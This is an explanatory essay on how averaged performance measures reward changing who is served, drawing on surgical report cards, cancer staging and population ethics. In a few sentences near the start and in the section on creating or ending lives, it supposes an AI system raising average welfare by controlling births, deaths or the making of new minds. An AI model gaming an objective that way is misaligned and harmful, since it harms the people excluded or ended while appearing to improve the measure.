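# How objectives averaged over the people served reward changing who is served

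## Two ways to raise an average

Patients and hospitals often judge a heart surgeon by her survival rate, the share of the people she operates on who leave hospital alive. She can raise that rate by operating better, or by refusing the sickest patients, since the rate leaves out anyone she doesn't operate on. Turning those patients away doesn't help them, and some may die because of it.

Anyone trying to raise an average over the people they currently serve can improve those people's outcomes or change who they serve. A school can raise its exam results by teaching well or by losing weak pupils. A job-training programme can raise its employment rate by picking applicants who would have found work anyway. In a recommender system, the software that chooses which videos or posts a user sees next, average user satisfaction can rise partly because dissatisfied users have left. Philosophers face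 the same issue when they ask whether a higher average level of welfare makes a world better, since who is counted can depend on who is born. An AI system that maximized average welfare would face this issue in practice if it had any control over which beings exist.

The surgeon can raise her survival rate more by turning away the sickest patients than by halving the risk of her surgery. Suppose that other doctors send her 100 patients in a year. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying from the operation. The other ten have a 30% risk, but all ten will die within the year without surgery. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 4.8 deaths and a survival rate of 95.2%. If she improves enough to halve the risk for every patient, she can expect 2.4 deaths and a rate of 97.6%. If she doesn't improve but turns away the ten sickest, she can expect 1.8 deaths among the remaining 90 and a rate of 98%.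 About seven of the ten she turns away die when surgery could have saved them.

An *outcome* is what the score records about one person, here survival (1) or death (0). The *objective* is the quantity that someone or something is trying to maximize, and the *optimizer* is whoever or whatever is trying to maximize it. The optimizer need not be one person. For published heart-surgery results in the UK, it is now the hospital's whole cardiac unit, because the profession no longer publishes results for individual surgeons, according to the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery's *Unit and Outcome Data*.

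The *served population* is the people who currently receive the service and whose outcomes therefore count, such as the patients the surgeon operates on. The *eligible population* is everyone who could have received it, which in the example is all 100. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* (Waterworth, Soon and colleagues, 2008) reports that doctors referred 382 non-emergency patients to six heart surgeons at Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester in the year from July 2002. Of these, 333 had an operation and 49 did not, so a survival rate for operations covers only the 333.

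Hospitals rarely keep a list of the patients they decide not to operate on. An operation is entered in the theatre records, but a decision not to operate may leave nothing an auditor could search for. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (2026) collects data on an urgent operation in which surgeons open the abdomen, for instance to repair a perforated bowel. In April 2024 it began to include patients who met the criteria for the operation but did not have it. The audit team found these patients hard to identify because there was "no well-defined event around which to organise data collection". The audit's first report on them covers 943 people from 91 hospitals, about half of the sites that send in data on operations.

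The *served average* is the sum of outcomes in the served population divided by its size. With survival as 1 and death as 0, that is the survival rate. The *total objective* is the sum without the division, which here is the number of patients who survive their operation. When the surgeon turns away her ten sickest patients, the served average rises from 95.2% to 98%, while the expected total falls from 95.2 survivors to 88.2.

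A *membership incentive* is a reward for changing who counts rather than improving anyone's outcome. A surgeon who cares about her survival rate has a membership incentive to refuse the sickest patients. A surgeon who cares about her number of survivors has a membership incentive to take on more patients, including people who would have lived without surgery. Both incentives come from the scoring method and exist whether or not anyone acts on them. How often surgeons do act on them is disputed.

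A falling average can also be good news. Guidance from the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery allows two consultants to operate together on a difficult case and have the result count towards the unit's record instead of either surgeon's. This is meant to ensure that high-risk patients who would benefit from surgery still get it. The Society accepts that raw mortality may rise over the years as a result.

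### Four ways to change who counts

The surgeon's main power is to refuse patients, and she sees each patient's notes before deciding. Transplant centres and training programmes that select their applicants are in much the same position.

*Attracting* works on people who have not yet come. A surgeon might court referrals of straightforward cases, but the method suits companies better because they can advertise to the customers they want. An optimizer can also use it when it is not allowed to turn anyone away. For example, a recommender system usually cannot reject a new user, but the material it promotes affects who signs up.

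*Driving out* removes people who are already being served. In English schools, one form of it is called off-rolling. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, defines this as taking a pupil off the school's roll without a permanent exclusion, mainly in the school's interests rather than the pupil's (Dan Owen, 2019, *What is off-rolling, and how does Ofsted look at it on inspection?*). A recommender can drive people out without anyone deciding to. If it serves some users badly and they stop coming back, the average over those who remain goes up.

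Surgeons have little of this power, because a patient stays on the record once the operation has begun. They do have a similar-looking loophole, because the survival figures described in the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery's *Outcome Data* cover only the time a patient spends in the hospital that performed the operation. A patient who moves to another hospital and dies there would still be counted, but as a survivor. This would misrecord the outcome without changing who was served.

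The last way is *creating or ending lives*. This can work when the average runs over whoever is alive at a given moment. The death of an unhappy person then removes that person from the calculation, and the birth of an unusually happy one raises the average without any change for those already living. A death does not help the surgeon, because her average covers everyone she has operated on and counts a patient who dies as a zero. Parents have a little power over who is alive, and governments have more, through policy on health, family planning and the environment. An AI system with enough control over births, deaths or the making of new minds could have more than either.

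### Triage and turnover

Some refusals that improve a surgeon's figures are justified. A person's *benefit* is the outcome they would have if served minus the outcome they would have if not served. For some patients, the benefit of an operation is zero or negative. Turning them away is justified triage, and a good surgeon would do it even if nobody measured the results.

Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) make a similar distinction in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*. They write that doctors usually use "risk aversion" to mean denying treatment to high-risk patients who might have benefited, out of fear that a bad result will harm the provider's reputation, referrals, privileges or pay. They say two other kinds of refusal may be good for patients. One spares a dying person a hopeless operation. In the other, a less experienced surgeon declines a difficult case and the patient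 goes to a more capable surgeon, which improves both the survival rate of the first surgeon's patients and this patient's chances.

Worry about the bad kind goes back to at least 1913, when Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to publish their results, warned that surgeons who thought too much about mortality would fail to do "desperate operations which we should do". His example was the removal of the stomach for cancer, which he thought was justifiable even with a death rate of 50%, since the alternative was almost certain death. These patients had a terrible average outcome but a very large benefit from surgery.

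In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of refusal has occurred. For about a quarter of the 49 patients at Wythenshawe who did not have surgery, the reason was plainly medical: their condition did not meet the criteria for an operation, their arteries were too poor for a bypass to work, or a less invasive procedure suited them better. Another 6% declined surgery themselves. The surgeons thought the remaining 68% too high-risk, which could describe either a patient whom surgery would probably kill or one with a great deal to gain from a dangerous operation. Only 57.6% of this high-risk group were alive two years later. Waterworth and colleagues believe that high-risk patients usually have the most to gain, but acknowledge that nobody knows how these patients would have fared with surgery.

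The emergency bowel patients present the same difficulty. Their median risk of dying from the operation was 41%, according to a risk score, and 76% of them died in hospital without it. That gap probably overstates how many lives surgery would have saved. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit notes that the score omits some conditions that affect a patient's risk, so the people whom doctors held back were probably sicker than their scores suggest. Doctors recorded inoperable disease as a reason in 11.9% of cases, and in 10.2% the patient had declined. Iain Moppett, who chairs the centre behind the audit, said that "sometimes surgery is not the best option" (Royal College of Anaesthetists, *First National NoLap Report launched today*, 2026).

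People also confuse natural turnover with a response to a membership incentive. The population served changes all the time, and its average changes too, without an optimizer causing it. Pupils move house, and users of a video site lose interest in videos. Referral habits can make one surgeon's patients sicker than another's. The Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery gives the example of an experienced surgeon who receives the riskier cases and so has worse raw results than a newly qualified colleague.

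Older Americans can leave government-run Medicare for a private plan, and those who do tend to cost less than the payment formula predicts. Plans might be trying to attract healthier people, or healthier people might prefer the plans. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report to Congress from the body that advises it on Medicare, concludes that it is often impossible to identify each factor separately with the available data. It adds that the government overpays whatever the cause. Whether plans try to attract healthier people may therefore not matter much for correcting the payments, but it matters a good deal for deciding whether to change the plans' incentives.

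Ofsted's definition and the usual meaning of risk aversion both depend on motive, such as whose interests the school had in mind or what the surgeon feared. They are hard to apply to an algorithm, which may have no motives in the ordinary sense. A test that also works for algorithms is whether the optimizer would have acted the same way if the people who left, or never got in, had still counted. A surgeon who refuses a patient whom surgery wouldn't help passes, because that patient's outcome would be the same either way. A surgeon who refuses one of Codman's cancer patients fails, because the patient's near-certain death would then count on her record even if she refused. A school passes when pupils move house for family reasons, because they would have moved under any scoring rule.

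### When the number of people is itself a choice

In the surgeon's case, everyone in the eligible population exists whatever she decides. *Population ethics* is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices that affect who exists. Should a couple have another child? How should a health service divide life-saving resources between the young, who may go on to have children, and the old, who will not? How much should a government spend on limiting climate change, if a hotter Earth would support fewer people? The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses these examples, among others, to introduce the subject in *Population axiology*. In each, the possible results contain different numbers of people, and often different people, so it is not enough to ask who gains and who loses. Population ethicists study how to rank such results from better to worse.

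Two of the simplest answers correspond to the two objectives above. The *average view* ranks populations by their average welfare, and the *total view* ranks them by their summed welfare. The two views always agree when the number of people is fixed, as Greaves points out, but they can rank populations differently when it varies. Philosophers have raised serious objections to both.

The parallel with surgery is close but not perfect, because a patient whom the surgeon turns away goes on living for a time, and we can ask what she lost by being refused. Someone who is never born has no outcome, so benefit can't be calculated as the difference between two outcomes.

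## What averages and totals reward

A new patient raises a clinic's average only if that patient's outcome is better than the current average. If the clinic serves N patients whose average outcome is A, admitting someone with outcome w makes the average (N × A + w)/(N + 1), a change of (w − A)/(N + 1). Dropping a patient with outcome w changes the average by (A − w)/(N − 1), so the average rises if that patient was doing worse than average. The total goes up by w when a patient with outcome w joins and down by w when that patient leaves. All of this assumes that one patient's arrival or departure doesn't affect the others' outcomes.

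Say the clinic has nine patients, each with a 0.95 chance of surviving the year, and two more people, P and Q, apply. P has a 0.98 chance of surviving if the clinic treats her and 0.96 if it doesn't. Q has a 0.70 chance with treatment and 0.20 without. Admitting P raises the clinic's expected survival rate from 0.95 to 0.953. Admitting Q lowers it to 0.925. A clinic that wants the highest average will therefore take P and refuse Q, even if it has room for both. A clinic that wants the highest total will take both, because any chance of survival above zero adds to the total.

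If the clinic has already admitted Q, it can get its average back to 0.95 by raising Q's chance of survival from 0.70 to 0.95 or by getting rid of Q. Getting rid of Q is usually much easier. Improving care for the other nine patients instead is also hard, because the clinic would have to cut their risk of death from 5% to about 2.2%.

One patient affects the average less in a big clinic. With 999 patients at 0.95, admitting Q would lower the average by only 0.00025. But a clinic 111 times as large will probably get more applicants like Q. If it gets 111 of them and admits them all, its average falls to 0.925, just as the small clinic's does.

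### How far removal can go

Unless every patient has the same outcome, someone is below the average, and dropping that person raises it. The clinic can then do the same again. The average for all eleven people is 0.93, and dropping Q raises it to 0.953. The nine original patients, at 0.95, are now slightly below average, so dropping one of them raises it again, to 0.9533. If the clinic drops the other eight as well, only P, who hardly needed treatment, is left, and the average is 0.98, the highest the clinic can get from these eleven people.

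Real clinics don't get close to that, partly because they often have to treat a minimum number of people. If the minimum is ten, a clinic gets its best average by picking the ten applicants with the highest chances.

Fixed costs can also stop the shrinking. Suppose the clinic's score is its average outcome minus each patient's share of a fixed cost F, which is F/N. When a patient leaves, each remaining patient's share rises, so dropping someone pays only if that person falls short of the average by more than F/N. If F is worth as much as one survival, each of the eleven patients' shares is about 0.09. Q is 0.23 below the average, so it still pays to drop Q. After that, nobody is more than 0.003 below the new average, so the fixed cost removes any reason to drop the patients who are only just below it.

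### Outcomes and benefit

Suppose the clinic has one free place and must fill it. It will choose P whether it maximizes its average or its total. The choice is the same because the clinic ends up with ten patients either way, and dividing both totals by ten doesn't change which is larger. The choices can differ only if the clinic may leave the place empty. If Q were the only applicant, a clinic maximizing its average would leave the place empty, while one maximizing its total would admit Q.

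But P barely needs the place. Her benefit is 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02, while Q's is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The table shows the results of each choice. Its last column gives the expected survivors among all eleven people, including anyone the clinic turns away.

| Who gets in | Served average | Total objective | Expected survivors among all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.950 | 8.55 | 9.71 |
| P only | 0.953 | 9.53 | 9.73 |
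| Q only | 0.925 | 9.25 | 10.21 |
| Both | 0.930 | 10.23 | 10.23 |

Giving the only free place to Q instead of P saves about half a life more in expectation, but it lowers both the average and the total.

Neither objective measures benefit, because both leave out what would have happened without treatment. The clinic's total rises by 0.98 when it treats P, although P would have had a 0.96 chance of surviving untreated. The clinic can even raise both its average and its total by harming someone. Suppose a third applicant, R, has a 0.97 chance of surviving if treated and 0.99 if left alone. Admitting R raises the average to 0.952 and the total by 0.97, but lowers R's chance of surviving by 0.02.

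Someone who maximizes a total also has a reason to serve more people than the service can treat well. Suppose the clinic could double its list to 18 by hurrying, but this would cut everyone's chance of survival to 0.60. The total would rise from 8.55 to 10.8. But if the nine new patients each had a 0.70 chance without treatment, all 18 people would be worse off, and the expected number of survivors among them would fall from 14.85 to 10.8. In practice, transplant programmes judged by the number of operations they perform face pressure to perform more.

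The clinic could instead score itself on benefit, but it would have to add up the benefits rather than average them. If the nine existing patients each benefited by 0.60, admitting Q would lower the average to 0.59, and a clinic maximizing that average would refuse Q again. The total gives the right answer for all three applicants. It rises by 0.50 if the clinic admits Q, rises by 0.02 if it admits P, and falls by 0.02 if it admits R.

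Nobody can observe a person's benefit, because the clinic either treats Q or doesn't, and it sees only one of the two outcomes. Waterworth and colleagues faced this problem with the heart patients whom surgeons in Manchester had turned down. But people can count the survivors among everyone who applied. That count equals the number who would have survived if the clinic had admitted neither applicant, plus the benefits of those it did admit. It therefore rises and falls with total benefit even if nobody knows what any one person gained, which is the reasoning behind fixed denominators.

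Outcomes are a good enough guide when everyone has the same chance of survival without treatment, because the applicants with the best outcomes are then also the ones who gain most. If everyone would certainly die without treatment, a person's outcome with treatment equals their benefit. The clinic goes wrong with P and Q because their chances without treatment are so different.

### Counting losses, and where to put zero

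People often score a service by bad outcomes, such as deaths, errors or complaints. With an average, this gives the same ranking as scoring by good outcomes, since the clinic with the lowest death rate also has the highest survival rate. But a total of bad outcomes rewards serving fewer people. The nine original patients face 0.45 expected deaths between them. P would add 0.02 and Q would add 0.30, and no possible patient would subtract any. A clinic that wanted as few deaths as possible among its patients would do best to have no patients. Similarly, a translation program makes the fewest errors when it translates nothing, and it has the lowest error rate when it translates only easy sentences.

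*Cancer Patient Survival* (1987), a report to Congress from the US General Accounting Office, gives a made-up example of two groups of cancer patients. The first group has 100 cases, with 60 survivors and 40 deaths. The second has 200 cases, with 120 survivors and 80 deaths. Both have a survival rate of 60%. If these were two hospitals, we might admire the second for having twice as many survivors. If they were two towns of equal size, we would worry about the second because it has twice as many cases. Counting deaths makes sense for the towns, where fewer cases would be good news, but much less sense for the hospitals, which could reduce their deaths by turning people away.

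Counting deaths instead of survivors lowers everyone's score by one point. When we count survivors, a survival is worth 1 and a death 0. When we count deaths as losses, a survival is worth 0 and a death −1. The gap between living and dying is the same in both cases.

Suppose we subtract a constant c from every outcome. The average falls by c whoever is in the clinic, so anyone who was above average still is. The total falls by c for each person served, so a clinic maximizing the total will admit only people whose original outcome is above c. It will admit everyone if c is 0, nobody if c is 1, and P but not Q if c is 0.75. The last case could arise if a funder awards one point for each survivor and deducts three for each death, since the expected score is then positive only for patients whose chance of survival is above 0.75.

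Scores of 0 and 1 seem natural enough for survival, but a satisfaction scale has no obvious zero. If a website adds up star ratings from 1 to 5, a furious user who gives one star raises the total by one. If it recodes the same ratings to run from −2 to 2, that user lowers the total by two. The user changes the average by the same amount on either scale. Anyone who wants to maximize total welfare therefore has to decide which lives count as zero, a decision that maximizing average welfare doesn't require.

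Each person's benefit is measured from the outcome they would have had without the service, which is 0.96 for P and 0.20 for Q.

### Moving people between groups

An average can also rise when someone moves from one group to another and nobody drops out of the records. Suppose the clinic has admitted Q, so its ten patients have an average survival chance of 0.925. A second clinic has nine patients with harder cases, each with a 0.50 chance. Q transfers there and still has a 0.70 chance. The first clinic's average rises to 0.95 and the second's rises to 0.52. Nobody's chance of survival has changed, so the average over all 19 patients is still 0.724.

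Q's outcome was below the first clinic's average and above the second's, so moving Q from the first to the second raised both averages. The same is true of any patient whose outcome lies between the two averages. The overall average is unchanged, because more of the 19 patients are now in the clinic with the lower average.

Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. Rogers, an American humorist, supposedly joked that people who left Oklahoma for California during the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states, though people began crediting him with the joke only decades after his death. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) introduced the name in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, where they reported the same effect among patients with lung cancer.

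Doctors stage lung cancer by the size of the tumour and whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes or other parts of the body. Feinstein and his colleagues compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. More of the 1977 patients were alive after six months, both overall and in each of the three main stages. But the 1977 patients had also had new kinds of scan, which detected spread that doctors would have missed in the earlier period. Patients with this spread were now put in a worse stage. They had a poorer outlook than patients in the stage they left and a better one than patients in the stage they joined, so moving them raised the survival rates of both stages, even without better treatment. When Feinstein and his colleagues grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not change, survival rates were similar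 in the two periods.

Moving people between stages can't explain why survival also rose overall. For that, Feinstein and colleagues pointed to a "zero-time shift", meaning that survival was counted from an earlier point in the disease. GAO illustrates this with an imaginary cancer that always kills ten years after it begins. If doctors find it in the sixth year, the patient lives four more years and doesn't count as a five-year survivor. If they find it in the fourth year, the same patient lives six more years and counts as a survivor, despite dying on the same day.

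Staging the same patients twice makes the size of the effect easier to see. Feinstein did this with another group of colleagues in 1990, first using only the older diagnostic information and then using everything available. *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading* (Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999) reports that 15% of patients moved from stages I and II into stage III with the newer information. Although no patient had lived any longer, six-month survival rose by six percentage points in stage I, to 89%, by one point in stage II, to 62%, and by five points in stage III, to 44%.

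Having more stages made the problem worse, because patients had more boundaries to cross. Under a five-stage system, 25% of patients changed stage, and survival in stage II rose by five points instead of one. Median survival in stage I rose from 31.6 to 46.9 months. Anyone comparing that figure with an older one could easily have thought that a new treatment had given patients an extra 15 months.

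A hospital judged on survival at each cancer stage could improve its score by looking harder for spread, though no one in these studies was trying to do so. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US accreditation standard that requires lung surgeons to take lymph nodes from at least four places in the chest. It describes an earlier study of 16,800 patients whose examined nodes were all clear of cancer. The more nodes had been examined, the longer these patients lived, up to about 11 to 16 nodes. That study's researchers attributed this to fewer staging mistakes, not to any effect on the disease. If a pathologist checks only two nodes, some patients with cancer in a third node will be placed in the "clear" group and lower its survival.

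Hospitals can check lymph nodes more thoroughly without treating anyone differently. In one comparison that Androutsopoulou and colleagues cite, a kit that prompted surgical teams to separate and label the nodes raised the share of operations meeting the benchmark from 14% to 77%. More thorough checking is still worthwhile, since doctors choose treatments partly by stage. But because it can also raise survival at each stage, such a rise is weak evidence of better treatment.

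Reshuffling patients among stages can't change the overall rate, so a simple check is to look at all the patients together. *Will Rogers revisited* did this for 3,592 people with colorectal cancer. Patients whose pathologists examined more nodes lived longer within the separate stages, as expected from the phenomenon, but they also lived longer in the group as a whole. Something besides reshuffling must therefore have contributed. Perhaps hospitals with thorough pathologists also had better surgeons.

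The overall survival rate can also mislead if the mix of patients changes. GAO points out that screening can bring in people with slow-growing tumours, some of which would never have caused symptoms. These patients do better than the average cancer patient, so counting them raises the survival rate, just as admitting P does. Still, after reviewing 12 common cancers with specialists, GAO found that patients really were living longer with all but one, though often by less than the published rates suggested.

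In the cancer studies, the averages rose while individual patients stayed the same. Averages can also rise while everyone gets worse off. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) show this in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* with an example of three people born in two periods. In the first version, two people with lifetime welfare of 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one person with 11 is born in the second, so the averages are 26 and 11. In the second version, everyone has one unit less, and the person who had 21 is born in the second period instead. The first period now contains only the person with 30, and the second contains the people with 10 and 20, so the averages are 30 and 15. Both averages have risen by four, although all three people are worse off.

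Tarsney and colleagues criticize a proposal by the philosopher Kalle Grill to judge a population by adding together the average welfare of each generation. This measure favors the version in which everyone is worse off, by 45 to 37. The ordinary total and the ordinary average both correctly rank that version lower, with the total falling from 63 to 60 and the average from 21 to 20. The mistake matters outside philosophy too because, as Tarsney and colleagues note, economists who model climate change often add up averages for successive periods in much the same way.

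Grill's method gives the ordinary average if we put everyone in a single group, and the total if we put each person in a group of their own. In both cases, nobody can move from one group to another. Tarsney and colleagues argue that any version in between, with several groups that people might move between, will sometimes favour a change that makes everyone worse off.

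## Surgical report cards and the avoidance of high-risk patients

In December 1990 New York's Department of Health published death rates for bypass surgery at hospitals across the state. In a bypass, a surgeon attaches a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. David Axelrod, the state's health commissioner, had worried about high death rates at some hospitals. The department first identified the hospitals only by number, but their names came out a day later, and a lawsuit led to the release of figures for individual surgeons, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*. Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. These publications became known as report cards.

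Both states adjusted their figures for risk. A statistical model uses facts such as other illnesses and earlier heart operations to predict each patient's chance of dying, and analysts compare the predicted deaths with the actual ones. If the model predicts five deaths among a surgeon's patients and four die, the surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.8.

With a good model, surgeons have little to gain from refusing patients just because they are high-risk, since the model already predicts more deaths among them. But surgeons may still have a reason to refuse, because they know things about patients that the model leaves out and because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation.

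### Bypass patients and heart attack patients

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this kind of selection in national Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, covering about 970,000 older people who had bypass surgery and 1.77 million who had heart attacks. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same years, a method called *difference-in-differences*. This removes national trends, such as the spread of bypass surgery to healthier patients. The method works only if New York and Pennsylvania would have followed the same trend as the other states without report cards.

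Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were before treatment by the cost of their hospital care and the number of days they spent in hospital over the previous year. In 1990 the average bypass patient in New York and Pennsylvania had $4,850 in hospital costs in the year before surgery. By 1994 this had fallen by 7%, to $4,511, after adjusting for inflation. It hardly changed in the rest of the country.

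Older people with heart disease in New York and Pennsylvania do not seem to have been getting healthier, judging by the records of heart attack patients. Surgeons can turn down bypass patients, since most bypasses are not emergencies, but they cannot keep heart attack patients out of the records. People who survive the first moments of a heart attack generally end up in hospital, almost always the first one they reach. Many of them are also candidates for a bypass, and in 1994, 16% of the older ones had one within a year. Their hospital costs from before the heart attack rose by 8.5% in the two states and by 9.4% elsewhere.

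After allowing for other differences between hospitals and states, Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards lowered the prior illness of bypass patients by 3.7% to 5.3%. The figure depends on whether they measured illness by cost or days, and on whether they assumed New York's report cards took effect in 1991 or 1993. They found no such fall among heart attack patients.

Bypass patients seem to have become healthier on average mainly because surgeons operated on more healthy people, not because they refused sick ones. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, against an average of 13.1%, and all the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. For patients who had been, the chance stayed about the same, except when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states with report cards to just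 Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. In that comparison, it fell by about one percentage point.

Sicker patients did become less likely to get a different treatment, *angioplasty*, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery to the heart and inflates a balloon to open the blockage. The share of sicker heart attack patients who had an angioplasty within a year fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, against an average of 8.8%. Bypass report cards may not have been the only cause, because New York also began to publish deaths after angioplasty in 1992, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). Fewer heart attack patients in the two states also had a bypass or an angioplasty within a day of reaching hospital. Dranove and colleagues suggest that this delay arose because it took time to select patients and sort them between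 hospitals.

The sorting caused by report cards may have improved the match between patients and hospitals, if teaching hospitals are better at difficult cases. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough stand-in for good hospitals. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were 11% to 19% less ill than before. Heart attack patients within each hospital also became more alike in how ill they had been.

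Even so, sicker patients fared worse overall. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, rose by a little over two percentage points, and repeat heart attacks rose by nearly half a point. In 1994, the rate of readmission for heart failure among all heart attack patients was 9.4%. Healthier patients had slightly fewer of these readmissions. Hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years.

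The evidence on deaths is much weaker. When Dranove and colleagues assumed that New York's report cards took effect in 1993, they estimated that the one-year death rate rose by 0.45 percentage points among all heart attack patients, against a base rate of 33%, and by 0.82 points among sicker patients. The first increase was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the second at the usual 5% level. Neither was significant when they assumed a 1991 start.

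When Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, the report cards appeared to reduce deaths within a year by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had found a similar improvement in New York and credited better care. Dranove and colleagues think the death rate fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. On their reading, the average outcome for bypass patients improved while sick heart attack patients, many of whom never had a bypass, did worse.

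Shahian and colleagues, who reviewed the research on risk aversion, call this measure of illness "idiosyncratic". It is crude, because about seven in ten heart attack patients had no hospital costs in the previous year, so it cannot distinguish between them, and the cost of a hip replacement is a poor indication of how healthy someone's heart is. But heart surgeons can't make patients look sicker on this measure by recording more about them, as they can with the risk factors in a report card.

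### What doctors reported in surveys

*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack, 1999) surveyed heart surgeons in New York, and 67% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the possible effect on their report card ratings. Surgeons with less than ten years in practice, or fewer than 100 cases a year, were more likely to refuse.

Burack also asked about aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. Surgeons were more willing to operate on a high-risk patient with a dissection than on a bypass patient with a similar risk. New York did not publish deaths from dissection surgery, so the difference looks like a direct effect of public reporting. But a dissection often kills quickly without surgery, so surgeons may also have been more willing to operate because these patients had more to gain.

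Schneider and Epstein found in 1996 that 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania were less willing to operate on high-risk patients after the report card appeared. Of the cardiologists who refer patients to them, 59% had more difficulty finding a surgeon for these patients.

Cardiologists who do stenting give similar answers. *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005) describes an anonymous survey of those whose results New York had published. According to Shahian and colleagues, 79% of respondents felt that the reports influenced whether they offered angioplasty to high-risk patients. A later survey, described in Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018), went to 456 cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts, which both publish stenting results. Of those who responded, 65%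 said that concerns about public reporting had led them at least twice to avoid a procedure that a patient needed, and 59% said colleagues had pressed them to avoid procedures because the patient might die.

It is hard to estimate from these answers how many patients were turned away. A surgeon who refuses one person a year and operates on 150 gives the same answer to Burack's question as one who refuses 20. Doctors who dislike report cards may also be more likely to reply, and they have a motive to stress the harm. The medical center's announcement gives no response rate, so its 65% could come from a small and unusually worried group. Still, so many doctors are unlikely to have invented behaviour that reflects badly on them.

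Surgeons' fear of losing business may be exaggerated. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) reports a 2011 survey of New York cardiologists, conducted two decades after the state first released surgeons' results. Nearly all knew about the report cards, but 75% said the cards had little or no effect on their referrals, and 71% had never discussed them with a patient. However, surgeons' colleagues and employers can also read the results, so surgeons might worry about them even if they don't expect to lose referrals.

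### Evidence that surgeons kept operating

Several studies of bypass surgery in New York found no avoidance of high-risk patients. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of bypass patients with a predicted risk of death of 7.5% or more rose 73%, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients rose 11.4%.

If New York's surgeons had been turning patients away, more of them might have gone to other states. Omoigui and colleagues found that the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio received 96 bypass patients a year from New York between 1989 and 1993, up from 61 a year in the 1980s, and that these patients were unusually high-risk. But the increase began before the first report card, and the clinic treated less than 1% of the New Yorkers who had a bypass in those five years. Peterson and colleagues found that the share of New York's Medicare patients who went to any other state for a bypass fell from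 between 12.5% and 14.3% in the late 1980s to 11.3% in 1992.

Results in other places are also fairly reassuring. In north-west England, the share of bypass patients who were high-risk rose from 15.4% to about 18% after public reporting began, while the death rate fell. In California, bypass patients' average predicted risk of death stayed at about 3% between 2003 and 2006, and their actual death rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%. But California's worst-rated hospitals started operating on healthier patients. Romano and colleagues found that the predicted death rate at those hospitals fell by a quarter. The hospitals may have begun refusing difficult cases, or cardiologists may have sent those cases to better hospitals.

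Glance and colleagues tested whether the best surgeons were avoiding the hardest cases. *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, a summary from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), describes their analysis of 57,150 bypass patients and 189 surgeons in New York between 1997 and 1999. High-risk patients tended to have better surgeons. For each ten-point increase in a patient's predicted risk, the surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.034 lower. The difference is small, but critics of report cards had feared the opposite pattern.

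These figures describe only people who had an operation, so they don't rule out avoidance. Glance's data could not include patients whom every surgeon refused. Bypass surgery was growing nationally when the number of high-risk patients rose in the early 1990s, so the rise might have been larger without report cards. Some of it may also reflect better record-keeping, since hospitals had a new reason to note every illness that would raise a patient's predicted risk. Dranove and colleagues avoided the problems of missing patients and changing records by studying heart attack patients and using their earlier hospital costs to measure illness, but those costs are a much cruder measure.

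Shahian and colleagues conclude that avoidance happens but that the evidence is "much more consistent and compelling" for stenting than for surgery. That seems right. For surgery, the best evidence of a shift in who gets treated is one study with a crude measure, and several studies with better clinical data but a narrower set of patients provide evidence against one. For stenting, researchers have repeatedly compared all heart attack patients, including those who never had the procedure, in states with and without public reporting.

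The American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015) describes one such comparison, by Waldo and colleagues, of 84,121 heart attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and six nearby states without public reporting. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of stenting were 19% lower in the two states that published results. Patients who had stents there had 29% lower odds of dying in hospital than those in the other states. But patients who did not have stents had 30% higher odds of dying, and the odds for all heart attack patients were 21% higher.

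This is the pattern you would expect if doctors improved their figures by leaving out patients they could have helped. But the states may have differed in other ways, and not every comparison finds more deaths. Among Medicare patients, Joynt and colleagues also found less stenting in reporting states, especially for people at high risk, but overall death rates after a heart attack were similar.

### New York stops counting patients in shock

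A change in New York's rules allowed a better test of whether public reporting was the cause. Some heart attacks damage the heart so badly that it can't pump enough blood to the other organs, a condition called *cardiogenic shock*. Opening the blocked artery early improves these patients' chances, but many still die. Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* puts the death rate at about 0.6% for planned stenting and at more than 40% for patients in shock. In 2006 New York began excluding patients in shock from its published stenting results, first as a trial and then permanently from 2008. If public reporting had deterred doctors from treating these patients, the change should have made them more willing to do so.

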